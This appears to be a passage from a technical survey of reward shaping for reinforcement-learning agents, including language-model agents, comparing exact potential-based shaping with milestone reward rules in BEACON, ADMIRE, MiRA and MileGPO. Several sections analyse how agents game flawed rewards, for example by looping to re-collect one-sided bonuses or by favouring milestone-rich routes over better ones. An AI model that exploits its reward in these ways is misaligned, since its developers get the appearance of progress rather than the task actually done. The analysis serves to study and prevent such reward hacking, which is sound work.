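The discounted shaping rewards add up to zero, so the run keeps its original return of 0.70. The run through the window passes no milestone before the exit, earns no shaping reward at any step, and keeps its return of 0.86. The window is still the best way out, although the designer's milestones don't cover it. It would remain the best even if the potential rewarded looking at the map on the wall. Under this rule, a bad milestone can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

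The guarantee is that no policy can raise its total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still earn shaping reward, so saying that a loop earns none goes too far.

### No other form is safe for every task

The theorem has a converse. Ng and colleagues show that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all by a positive factor, may lead to a worse policy if it lacks the potential form. Bonuses without this form can still be harmless, but that depends on the task.

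Rewarding each milestone only once stops the loop, but as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes, it can still change which runs score higher. With one-time bonuses of 0.2 each for the key and the door, the door run is worth about 1.05 from the start, more than the window run's 0.86. If each bonus is below about 0.09, the window run stays ahead. But the designer has to know about the window to work out that limit, and could then have put it on the milestone list.

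### Ng and colleagues' subgoal potential

Ng and colleagues already used subgoals to build a potential. In one of their tests, an agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and every step costs 1. They estimated the reward still to come as

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The formula treats the five legs of the journey as equally long, and the 0.5 assumes that the agent is halfway through the current one. Each flag raises the potential by t/5, so apart from a constant, this is the share of subgoals completed multiplied by t.

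The ideal potential for a state is the best return the agent can achieve from it, so a designer can try to estimate the reward still to come. With the ideal potential, the best action in any state would earn an average immediate reward of 0, including the shaping reward, and every worse action would earn less. An agent could then act perfectly by choosing the action with the highest average immediate reward. But a designer who already knew these values would not need to train the agent.

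### Keeping a record of milestones

Φ is a function of the state, so the state has to show which milestones the agent has already reached. If the state lists only where the agent is and what it is holding, it doesn't show whether the agent has visited the first flag. Ng and colleagues therefore added the collected flags to the state. A language-model agent's state is the whole conversation so far, which usually contains this information if the tools' replies reveal which milestones the agent has reached.

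The sum still telescopes without such a record, as long as the program that computes the rewards keeps track of the milestones and, at each step, subtracts the potential it added at the previous step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, use this to extend the guarantee to agents that see only part of their surroundings. But learning becomes harder, because the same action in what looks to the agent like the same state earns different rewards depending on earlier events it can't see.

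*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds such a record to a potential for robot arms. Without it, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends in a state with a low potential, so its total reward is nearly the same as that of a robot that never grasped the object. The record holds the highest milestone reached so far, which never goes down, and has its own potential. The paper includes the record in the state and proves that the theorem still applies. But its stated purpose is to stop a late failure from erasing earlier progress, which conflicts with what the theorem requires at the end of a run.

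### The end of a run

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) is harmless only if it is zero or the same for every run. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first gives a total of 100 + 10γ and entering the second gives 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

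The same thing happens in the key-and-door task if the agent keeps its potential at the exit. The door run ends with all three milestones, which adds 0.95⁸ × 1 and raises its return to 1.36. The window run ends with only the exit milestone, which adds 0.95⁴ × 1/3 and raises its return to 1.13, so the slower door route now has the higher return.

Grześ concludes that the potential has to be zero wherever a run stops, whether it succeeded, failed or ran out of time. Suppose the agent takes the key, opens the door, and then wanders until it reaches a ten-step limit. The last step must subtract 2/3 from its reward, which cancels everything it earned for the key and the door. Under the theorem, a failed run therefore can't keep partial credit, so Xu and colleagues' record can protect progress only until the run ends. The robot that dropped the object loses its credit if the program then sets the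 milestone potential to zero, and the guarantee no longer holds if the program doesn't.

(Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential in place when time runs out. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover is at most 4% of the largest potential. With γ = 0.95 and ten steps, it would be 60%, and without discounting it would be all of it.)

### Milestones revised during training

ADMIRE rewrites its milestone lists and MileGPO finds new milestones in every group of runs, whereas the original proof assumes that the potential never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that vary over time:

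F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. Each potential has to be the one in force when the agent arrived, and then the sum telescopes as before. Suppose the agent is holding the key, with a potential of 1/3, when a new list without the key replaces the old one. The next step still has to subtract the 1/3 that the agent has already received. If the program looks up the old state in the new list, it subtracts 0 and the agent keeps the credit.

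The potential doesn't have to converge for the best policy to stay unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with random potentials that kept changing throughout training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the same result to keep improving a potential while the agent learns.

This flexibility has limits. Researchers have tried converting arbitrary bonuses into time-varying potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later work showed that this conversion can change the best policy. If the potential depends on the action, shaping no longer subtracts the same amount from every action's value in a state, so the learner has to correct for the difference when it chooses an action.

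### Why comparing whole runs gains nothing

All attempts in a GRPO group start from the same state, so shaping with an exact potential subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every score. The group average falls by the same amount and the standard deviation stays the same, so the group-relative advantages are the same as without shaping. If every attempt in a group fails, an agent that opened the door gets the same score as one that never left the first room. Milestone rewards were mainly meant to help with such groups, but a milestone reward that meets all the conditions adds no learning signal to them.

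GRPO can't recover the difference from the rewards' timing either, because it gives every action in a run the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) traces this to the assumption that the only reward comes at the end and isn't discounted.

Mixing discount factors makes things worse. Suppose the designer uses γ = 0.95 in the shaping formula but adds up each run's rewards without discounting. Each step after a milestone then subtracts 5% of the current potential, and nothing offsets this penalty. The run that opens the door and wanders until step 10 gets a total of about −0.22, while a run that does nothing gets 0. In a group where every run fails, the agent would learn to leave the key alone. Setting γ to 1 in the shaping formula removes the penalty and makes the total constant again.

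### Credit for single steps

A potential can affect training when the algorithm scores steps separately. If there is no discounting and each step's score is the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, shaping subtracts the potential of the state in which the agent took the step. In the earlier wandering run, steps 1 and 2, up to taking the key, each score 0. Steps 3 to 5, up to opening the door, each score −1/3, and each wandering step scores −2/3. If the algorithm compares all these steps with one shared average, the useful steps get more credit than the wandering, even though shaping added nothing to the run's total reward.

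This helps less than it seems to. The amount subtracted depends on the state, not on the action the agent chose there, so its effect on the policy averages out over many runs. It can reduce the noise in the updates, especially if the potential resembles the true chance of success. But if every attempt fails, the updates contain only noise.

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do not set the potential to zero at the end of a run, so failed runs still provide a useful training signal. They train language-model agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several simulated apps. A typical task is to move the wake-up alarm and switch off the other alarms, and a set of executable checks determines whether the agent succeeded. ProCredit reruns these checks after every turn and uses the share that pass as the potential. A run's score is its outcome reward plus half of its final share,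 so failed runs keep partial credit. One version changes only this score in GRPO. The full method also gives each turn credit for the outcome and the progress from that turn onwards. The table gives success rates on 168 test tasks, averaged over three training runs, for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

| Training | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with outcome reward | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
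| Final progress added to each run's score | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Final progress added, plus credit for each turn | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

Adding progress to the score of the whole run gave no consistent gain, even though failed runs could then receive different scores. Crediting the turn that made the progress raised success by a further 2 to 6 points. The discount factor had a larger effect. With γ = 0.95 instead of 1, the full method's success rate fell to between 65% and 69%, because the same step received less reward in a longer successful run. The agents learned to take fewer turns, and success fell mainly on the harder tasks.

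Ma and colleagues argue that their rule still leaves the best policies unchanged if the task is solvable, because any success scores higher than any failure. Solvability is the kind of extra assumption that the converse allows for. The argument holds if some policy always succeeds, but can fail if none does. Suppose one policy succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise passes no checks, while another succeeds 35% of the time and otherwise passes two-thirds of them. Their average scores are 0.60 and 0.74, so training would favour the policy that succeeds less often.

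### Shaping as a head start

Many algorithms evaluate an action before the run ends, by adding its immediate reward to an estimate of what will follow. An exact potential affects these algorithms more directly. When the agent first takes the key, it receives 0.317 at once. Its estimates don't yet include the later step that will take this credit back, so it becomes more likely to take the key again.

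*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows exactly how this affects Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the entry for the action just taken towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

One learner receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros. A second receives no shaping rewards but starts with every action in state s valued at Φ(s). When the first learner takes the key, it moves its estimate from 0 towards the shaping reward, 0.317. The second also starts from 0 and moves towards the discounted starting value of holding the key, 0.95 × 1/3 ≈ 0.317. Wiewiora proves by induction that the two learners make the same changes to their tables as long as they have the same experiences.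 Their tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If they choose actions by comparing Q-values, as almost all such learners do, they also behave identically.

Exact shaping therefore acts like a set of starting values, whose influence fades as the agent's own estimates improve. Wiewiora notes that if these values are too low, a learner may need exponentially many steps to find the goal, whereas in deterministic environments, values that are too high keep the search manageable. In the key-and-door task, the share of milestones completed tends to be too low, since it is 0 at the start, where the true best return is 0.86. Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones would fix this. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that learning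 speed depends on such choices even though the best policy doesn't.

Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence fails if the potential changes over time, because a starting value can't reflect later revisions. Nobody can fill in a table of starting values for a language model, so shaping rewards are more practical there. A similar identity holds for methods with a value network, or critic. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, if the critic's estimate is exactly the original value minus the potential, the shaped learning signal equals the unshaped one. MiRA doesn't satisfy this identity because its critic trains on outcomes alone, while its returns include the extra rewards.

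### Do exact potentials help in practice?

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of adding rewards when training a simulated humanoid robot to run. Rewards for an upright body, a target height and symmetrical joints were either given directly at every step or converted into potentials. The potentials sped up learning only marginally but made it more predictable, with about half the variance in the final result across ten training runs. Changing the weight of a shaping term from a tenth to ten times its normal value also did much less damage with potentials. Agents with direct rewards followed them more closely, running at an average height of 0.596 metres when the target was 0.60, compared with 0.639 for agents with potentials. The shaping was not exactly potential-based, however, because γ was 1 in the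 shaping formula and 0.99 in the learning algorithm. Jeon and colleagues chose this after finding that discounting inside the formula made training unstable.

Xu and colleagues report larger gains with a real robot arm. After 20 minutes of training with their method, the arm succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg. With rewards from a version of ReWiND, it succeeded 8 times with the box and 5 with the peg, and with only a success signal it never succeeded at either task. After an hour with their method, it unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 attempts, while the other two methods never succeeded. But the methods also differ in how they judge progress from the camera images, so we can't tell from these results how much the potential form contributed.

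Khabibullaev and Dandekar isolated the effect of the reward by training 160 agents with the same algorithm, PPO, on two small grid tasks. They chose their comparisons and statistical tests in advance. The agent has to get through the only opening in a wall or in a line of deadly lava, and it sees only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. A third group of agents earned a bonus for getting closer in a straight line but received no penalty for moving away. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

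| Added reward | Lava, 7 × 7 | Lava, 5 × 5 | Wall, 7 × 7 | Wall, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Bonus for getting closer | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned the task. They moved back and forth to collect it, as the key-and-door agent does when it gets a reward for every pick-up. Agents with the straight-line potential received the same information in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Most of them learned the task, but no better than agents without any extra reward. Only the shortest-path potential helped, and only in the lava task, where agents without extra reward had trouble finding the opening. The theorem guarantees that a misleading potential won't change the best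 policy, but whether agents learn faster depends on whether the potential leads them through the opening. The researchers computed the shortest-path potential from a complete map, which a designer working from a few successful runs doesn't have.

The rule about endings also had a side effect. These potentials are negative distances that rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so any ending raises the potential to 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earns about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Dying brings no advantage over a whole run, but an untrained agent hasn't learned that yet. With the larger view, 53% of early training runs under this potential ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Milestone potentials have the opposite problem. They start at 0 and rise, so shaping penalizes every ending, including success.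 In the key-and-door run, the last step earns 1 for reaching the exit, but shaping subtracts 2/3.

In the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned and circled until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the cause was the small reward that an agent gets for each step it stands still when the potential is negative. They raised the potential by 1 everywhere except at the end of a run, which turns that reward into a penalty, but two of ten new agents still never learned, and the cause remains unknown.

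## Reward rules used in practice

In BEACON, ADMIRE, MiRA and MileGPO, failed runs keep some credit for the milestones they reached, whereas an exact potential cancels that credit when the run ends. The four methods differ mainly in which steps get the credit. The comparison below uses a run in which the agent picks up the key at step 2, opens the door at step 5, and wanders until time runs out at step 10.

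### A one-time bonus

The simplest rule pays a fixed bonus b the first time a run reaches each milestone:

reward at step t = outcome reward + b × (number of milestones first reached at step t).

With b = 0.2 each for the key and the door, the failed run that reaches both milestones keeps 0.4. A run that takes the key but never finds the door keeps 0.2, and a run that does nothing gets 0, so GRPO can rank the three even though all of them failed.

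The rule is not policy-invariant. The window route keeps the higher return only if the bonus is small enough and the algorithm discounts later rewards, which GRPO normally doesn't do. Without discounting, both routes score 1 for the outcome, so any bonus gives the door route the higher return. When every attempt in a group succeeds, shrinking the bonus doesn't weaken the effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A bonus of 0.001 produces the same advantages as a bonus of 0.2. The problem disappears if every milestone is necessary. If the door were the only route, every successful run would collect the same 0.4.

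Another weakness is that the reward arrives only when the agent reaches a milestone, so the algorithm can misjudge the steps before it. If it gives the whole run one score, steps spent wandering also get credit for opening the door. If it scores each step only by that step's own reward, walking from the key to the door earns nothing, even though the agent has to get there to open it.

### BEACON: credit for the steps before a milestone

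Wang, Yan and colleagues released BEACON in May 2026 to fix two faults they had measured in GRPO on ALFWorld. Partially successful attempts, which made up 39–47% of all attempts, received no reward. At the peak, more than 40% of the actions repeated in identical states also received contradictory credit. The positive and negative credit for repeated actions mostly cancelled out, at worst leaving less than 20% of the total.

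BEACON takes its milestones from the environment's feedback rather than from successful runs. It uses text replies in ALFWorld, page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product in WebShop, and the built-in signals for completed subgoals in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments. This requires hand-written checks, but it lets BEACON reward progress before the agent has ever succeeded, which ADMIRE and MileGPO can't do.

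The program cuts each run into segments that end at milestones. The failed run has two completed segments, steps 1–2 and steps 3–5, and an unfinished one, steps 6–10. If milestone k is reached at step t_k, a step t in the segment leading up to it earns

r_t = R × γ^(t_k − t),

where R is the reward for a milestone and γ is 0.95. Here γ reduces the reward for steps further before the milestone. With R = 1, steps 1 and 2 earn 0.95 and 1, and steps 3 to 5 earn 0.90, 0.95 and 1. The wandering earns nothing.

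BEACON then compares each step's reward with an average over the runs that reached the same milestone. Suppose a second run takes the key only at step 6. Its first six steps earn between 0.77 and 1 and average 0.88, while the first run's two steps average 0.975. BEACON subtracts the mean of these two averages, 0.93, from every step's reward in both segments. In the slower run, steps 1 to 4 get negative credit and steps 5 and 6 get positive credit. Nothing that happens after the agent takes the key affects this comparison.

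The full advantage is

advantage = whole-run advantage + λ × (r_t − average reward per step in the matching segments),

with λ = 1. The first term is GRPO's usual comparison of final outcomes.

The average BEACON subtracts includes only runs that take the key, so BEACON doesn't directly reward taking the key over not taking it. If only one run takes it, at step 2, the average is that run's own, 0.975. Taking the key then gets +0.025, and the step before it gets −0.025.

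The formula also matches milestones by the order in which each run reaches them, rather than by what they are. If the exit counts as a milestone, it is the first one on the window route, so BEACON compares the four steps to the exit with the two steps to the key. In a group with one run of each kind, the first step towards the window gets about −0.09 and the first step towards the key gets about 0. BEACON therefore penalises the best route for taking longer to reach its first milestone. The rule is not policy-invariant, and the paper doesn't claim that it is.

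### BEACON's results

The table gives success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. GiGPO is the earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state.

| Method | ALFWorld, short tasks | ALFWorld, long tasks | ALFWorld, all | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.7% | 53.5% | 72.8% | 21.1% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 90.7% | 79.5% | 86.1% | 25.8% | 65.0% |
| BEACON | 96.8% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 45.3% | 75.6% |

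With a 7-billion-parameter model, success on the long tasks rose from 64.7% with GRPO to 90.0% with BEACON.

These gains are large, but the long tasks all seem to be two-object tasks, since every method in the paper has the same success rate on both. Two-object tasks have more milestones than the others, which should suit BEACON. The comparison with GiGPO is also less certain than it looks. When Qian and colleagues retrained GiGPO with twice as many updates and more steps per attempt, it reached 76.2% on WebShop, slightly above BEACON's 75.6%. BEACON might improve with the same changes, but nobody has published that test. Each BEACON figure comes from a single training seed.

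Wang, Yan and colleagues also report that the share of useful samples rose from 23.7% with GRPO to 82.0% with BEACON, but the two figures don't seem to count the same thing. The GRPO figure includes only full successes, although 39% of attempts were partial successes at the end of training. The BEACON figure also includes partial successes, but these had fallen to 13%, so most of the 82.0% must be full successes. Much of the increase therefore comes from the agent succeeding more often. The share of samples with almost no advantage is a cleaner measure. By the end of training, it was about 55% with GRPO and 10% with BEACON.

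### ADMIRE: credit for the steps after a milestone

ADMIRE has one rule for successful runs and another for failed ones. A step matches the next milestone on the list if the similarity between the two descriptions, s_t, is above 0.75. If the list has K milestones and the agent has matched k of them, the milestone reward is:

- in a successful run, s_t at a step that matches a milestone and 0 at every other step
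- in a failed run, k/K at every step, plus 0.5 × s_t at a step that matches a milestone.

Zheng and colleagues multiply this by a weight that starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% each epoch. They add the result to the outcome reward, which every step of the run receives, and subtract 0.5 for an invalid action.

Suppose the list is "key, door, exit" and each match has a similarity of 0.9. At the starting weight, the failed run earns:

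| Step | What happens | Milestone reward × 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks to the key | 0 |
| 2 | takes the key | 0.235 |
| 3–4 | walks to the door | 0.10 each |
| 5 | opens the door | 0.335 |
| 6–10 | wanders | 0.20 each |

The wandering earns twice as much per step as the walk to the door, because the rule pays for how far the agent has got and not for what the step contributes. (The table follows the paper's pseudocode, in which k rises during the run. The text instead defines k as the total for the whole run, in which case every step earns at least 0.20, including the first.)

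ADMIRE's reward rules limit the damage. A step in a failed run can earn at most 0.45, while a step in a successful run earns at least 0.5, even if the action is invalid. Dropping the key and taking it again doesn't produce a second match, because the program is already checking for the door. ADMIRE also bases each step's advantage on that step's reward alone, so prolonging the run can't raise the scores of earlier steps. If the algorithm added up the rewards, five steps of wandering would earn as much as reaching the exit.

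The rule is not policy-invariant. Until GPT-4o revises the list, a successful run through the door earns extra reward at three steps, while a successful run through the window earns no extra reward.

Zheng and colleagues tested the parts of the split rule on AndroidWorld and MobileMiniWob++. Removing k/K from failed runs, which left only the rewards at matches, caused the largest drop in success. This supports the idea that failed runs need more than a few isolated rewards. Adding k/K to successful runs also reduced success. The researchers argue that the outcome reward is enough for these runs and that an extra reward at every step makes the important steps stand out less.

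Success on MobileMiniWob++ rose slightly, from 61.1% to 62.0%, when the weight stayed at 0.3 throughout training instead of decaying. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the milestones stay useful late in training, but there may be a simpler explanation. When every attempt in a group fails, the outcome reward is zero, so the weight multiplies the whole reward except any penalties for invalid actions. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight. The weight also cancels when every attempt succeeds, so the decay matters mostly in groups with both successes and failures.

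This would also help explain why performance on AndroidWorld stayed high for starting weights anywhere between 0.3 and 0.75, although it fell at 0.9.

### MiRA: credit for predicted progress

MiRA rewards the change in the progress P that its potential critic predicts:

r′ = r + α × (P(s′) − P(s)), with α = 0.3.

This rule resembles potential-based shaping but omits the γ in front of P(s′). Suppose γ = 0.95 and the critic predicts 1/3 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Taking the key adds 1/3 to the reward. Dropping it one step later subtracts 1/3, but that loss is discounted to 0.95 × 1/3 at the moment the agent takes the key. Each cycle therefore gives a net gain of 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017, before multiplying by α.

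That gain is too small to matter here. Repeating the cycle forever is worth about 0.17, which is less than the 1/3 the agent gets for taking the key and keeping it, and much less than the 2.05 from the loop that gives 0.2 per pick-up. Wang, Gooding and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9 in training, which doubles the gain per cycle, but the weight of 0.3 then cuts it to 0.01.

A little algebra shows where the profit comes from:

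P(s′) − P(s) = [γP(s′) − P(s)] + (1 − γ)P(s′).

The part in square brackets is exact potential-based shaping. The rest is a small reward at every step for being in a state with high predicted progress, whether or not the agent is still advancing.

The end of the run matters more. MiRA doesn't set the potential to zero there, so the failed run keeps 0.3 × 2/3, or 0.2, before discounting. Successful runs keep their credit too. With γ = 0.95, the door run is worth 0.945 and the window run 0.943, if the critic gives the window run credit only for reaching the exit. Under the task's own rewards, the window was well ahead, at 0.86 to 0.70. (With a discount factor of 0.9, the window would stay ahead, because the longer route loses more.)

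Wang, Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that practical methods like theirs give up the strict guarantee, and call their approach "pragmatic shaping". But they later argue that the extra reward doesn't pull the best policy away from finishing the task, because the value critic learns only from final outcomes. This doesn't follow, because the agent still trains on returns that include the extra reward. Their poor results with larger weights on that reward also count against the argument.

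### MileGPO: credit for approach, no charge for retreat

MileGPO adds milestone credit to a reward for being close to the goal:

r = 10 × 0.2^d + 2.5 × (rise in milestone potential − 0.25 × rise in trap potential).

Here d is the number of steps from the new state to the goal, and a fall in either potential counts as zero. Taking the key from one step away raises the milestone potential by 0.8, which adds 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0 to the reward. If the key is two steps from the exit, the distance part adds only 0.4. The milestone part stays between −0.625 and 2.5, but it can easily outweigh the distance part far from the goal.

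If the agent drops the key, the milestone part subtracts nothing, and picking the key up again earns another 2.0. None of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's 20 agents learned their grid task with a similar one-sided bonus. MileGPO avoids this problem because it doesn't add later rewards to an action's credit. It compares each action only with the other actions that the group took from the same state. Dropping the key therefore gets no credit for picking it up later, and it scores worse than a step towards the door. The distance part also gives less reward for moving away from the exit. But if every run made the same useless move from a state, MileGPO has no other action to compare it with.

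Qian and colleagues don't explain why they ignore retreats. One possible reason is that the potential measures how close the agent is to a good milestone, not how many milestones it has completed. In the eight-run example, the key has a weight of 1 and the door a weight of 0.72. When the agent has left the key and is still two steps from the door, the potential has fallen from 1 to about 0.03. A rule that subtracted reward for retreats would therefore penalize the agent for setting off towards the door.

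A failed run gets the same milestone credit as a successful one for the same moves, as long as another attempt in the group succeeded. The milestone correction to a step's advantage is multiplied by 0.2 on ALFWorld and by 1 on WebShop.

Qian and colleagues state plainly that this is "a one-sided credit rule rather than policy-invariant potential shaping".

### Why these systems give up the guarantee

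The table shows what the failed run keeps under each rule, with the settings used in the examples.

| Rule | What it pays for | What the failed run keeps | Policy-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact potential | Discounted change in potential, repaid at the end | Nothing in total | Yes |
| One-time bonus | First arrival at a milestone | 0.4 in total | No |
| BEACON | Steps that lead up to a milestone | 0.90 to 1 at each of steps 1–5, before subtracting the average | No |
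| ADMIRE | Matches only, if the run succeeds; every step after the first match, if it fails | 0.10 to 0.335 at each step from step 2 | No |
| MiRA | Undiscounted change in predicted progress | 0.2 in total, before discounting | No |
| MileGPO | Approach to a milestone | Full milestone credit, if another attempt succeeded | No |

The designers departed from the theorem so that an agent that opened the door before failing would learn more from its attempt than one that never left the first room. An exact potential prevents this when GRPO compares whole runs. Leaving the milestone credit in place allows it, but also lets a route with more milestones outscore a better route with fewer.

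Ng and colleagues' theorem is about the sum of rewards over a run, so it also doesn't cover how BEACON, ADMIRE and MileGPO use their milestone rewards. These three systems compare steps with an average instead of adding up the milestone rewards over the whole run. This gives the agent less reason to repeat a milestone, but the rewards can still discourage a route that the milestones leave out.

Neither the theorem nor the four papers' experiments show how much losing the guarantee matters. None of the papers compares its rule with an exact potential or tests whether its agents still find a shortcut that skips the milestones.

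## Following the successful path versus giving dense feedback

Milestone rewards give an agent more feedback by rewarding it for reaching milestones that earlier successful runs had in common. They may also limit the agent to the way those runs happened to succeed. Whether that is a real drawback depends on which of two properties "fidelity" refers to.

### Two kinds of fidelity

Outcome fidelity is how closely a reward tracks real success at the task. Path fidelity is how closely a reward ties the agent to the route that an expert or earlier successful runs took. Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between fidelity and density, where fidelity means outcome fidelity.

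A reward's outcome fidelity is separate from whether it favors one route. Suppose an agent has to leave a building, and the successful trajectory takes a key and opens the door. If a detector counts the door as open whenever the agent touches the handle, the reward has poor outcome fidelity, even if the door is the only way out. If the agent could also climb through a window, rewards for the key and the door steer it away from that route, even with a perfect detector. A single reward for either taking the key or climbing through the window gives early feedback on both routes without tying the agent to either.

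At one extreme, imitation trains the agent to copy the expert's action at every step. It gives the most feedback and keeps the agent as close as possible to the expert's path, but the training doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task. At the other extreme, outcome reward lets the agent take any route and gives it feedback at most once per run. Milestone rewards lie between the two.

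### The case for a conflict

Adding checkpoints gives the agent more feedback but arguably less freedom to find a better route. The checkpoints come from observed successes, so each new one rewards the agent for following those runs a little more closely. Those runs may have been clumsy, or may have used only one of several good routes.

This can happen in the key-and-door task. Suppose the agent in the ordinary eight-step run spends steps 3 and 4 searching a drawer and a cupboard, and finds nothing. Another agent could skip the searches, open the door at step 3 and reach the exit at step 6. A third could climb through the window and reach the exit at step 4. The table gives the return of each run, with γ = 0.95, under two sets of one-time bonuses, each set totaling 0.4.

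| One-time bonuses | Door, with the searches | Door, without the searches | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 each for the key and the door | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 for each of the eight steps | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.90 |

The 1.05, for example, is 0.95 × 0.2 for the key, plus 0.95⁴ × 0.2 for the door, plus 0.95⁷ for the exit.

Without bonuses, the window is the best route. Either set of bonuses puts the door ahead, so a perfect learner would now choose the wrong way out. Spreading the bonuses over all eight steps doesn't make this worse, but it creates a second problem. Skipping the useless searches gains the agent 0.09 with two checkpoints but less than 0.01 with eight. Without discounting, the agent with eight checkpoints would even earn more by searching the drawer and the cupboard (1.4) than by skipping them (1.3). The agent loses bonus reward only when leaving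 the observed route makes it miss a step where a bonus was placed, and larger bonuses increase that loss.

The argument's weakest claim is that every checkpoint copies more of the route. Rewarding a search of the cupboard does this, but rewarding a step that every success requires does not. If the window is bricked up, for example, rewarding the key and the door no longer rules out another way to succeed. More checkpoints also don't always mean more feedback. Every run in the earlier examples looks at the map, so rewarding that would raise every score by the same amount.

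Tasks differ in how often they allow more than one route to success. In MiRA's test on web tasks, about 40% of the successful runs had at least one subgoal unmarked, so alternative routes may be common in such tasks.

### Copying every step

Wang, Yan and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate the runs of an oracle, an expert that already knows how to do each household task in ALFWorld. The model succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 91.4% when they trained it with BEACON.

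They conclude that BEACON's agent discovers better strategies than the oracle's. This doesn't follow, because the oracle's own runs presumably all succeed, and the 43% measures how well the model copied them. An imitator that makes one wrong move can end up in a state the oracle never visited, where it has no example to follow. Paul and colleagues say a simple imitator's errors are likely to grow with the square of the number of steps. They also note that imitation can't do better than the expert, so they use it only as a starting point for reinforcement learning with subgoals.

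### How many checkpoints, and where

The BEACON paper also has the most direct tests of how reward density and placement affect learning. The table gives success rates for the same model.

| Version of BEACON | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half the milestones dropped | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Reward only at the milestone itself | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Five random positions used as milestones | 74.2% | 57.6% |
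| Equal reward for every step up to a milestone | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| No milestones (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |

Random milestones beat no milestones by only 1.4 points on ALFWorld, or about two of the 128 test runs, so cutting a run into segments achieves little unless the cuts fall at meaningful events. With half the real milestones, BEACON kept 54% of its advantage over GRPO on ALFWorld and 61% on WebShop. Using more of the real milestones therefore helped, and the argument that following the successful path conflicts with giving dense feedback depends on this.

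But these results don't show that denser feedback has a drawback. BEACON's milestones on ALFWorld are events such as picking up or heating an object, which the task usually requires whatever route the agent takes. Wang, Yan and colleagues warn that the comparisons between segments may become noisy if milestones are too close together, but they used the milestones that occur naturally in each task and didn't test denser ones.

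BEACON also shows that a reward can be dense without favoring steps that resemble an earlier run. It rewards the steps before a milestone according to how soon the milestone follows. Restricting the reward to the milestone lowered success by 10.2 points on ALFWorld and 13.5 on WebShop. With the full method, milestone steps on ALFWorld received on average 0.84 times as much credit as other steps, compared with 1.37 times for GRPO and 2.36 times for GiGPO. Wang, Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that concentrating credit on milestones penalizes the steps needed to reach them, but the three methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

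Under the paper's formula, the version with equal rewards should learn exactly as GRPO does. If every step up to a milestone earns the same reward R, the average reward per step is also R, and subtracting the average leaves zero. Wang, Yan and colleagues instead say that equal credit misleads the agent by hiding the difference between critical and preparatory steps. The equal-reward version scored within a point of GRPO on ALFWorld but 7.3 points higher on WebShop, which the formula can't explain. Either the code differs from the formula, or two single training runs can differ by that much by chance. If it is chance, several of the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences.

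### Revised and fixed milestone lists

If a milestone list follows a poor route, ADMIRE rewrites it when the agent produces a better run. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that first scrolls through a long page and later learns to use the search bar. They compared revised lists with fixed lists written by people given the same instructions as GPT-4o. For the smaller model, they also tried the final lists from the larger model's training.

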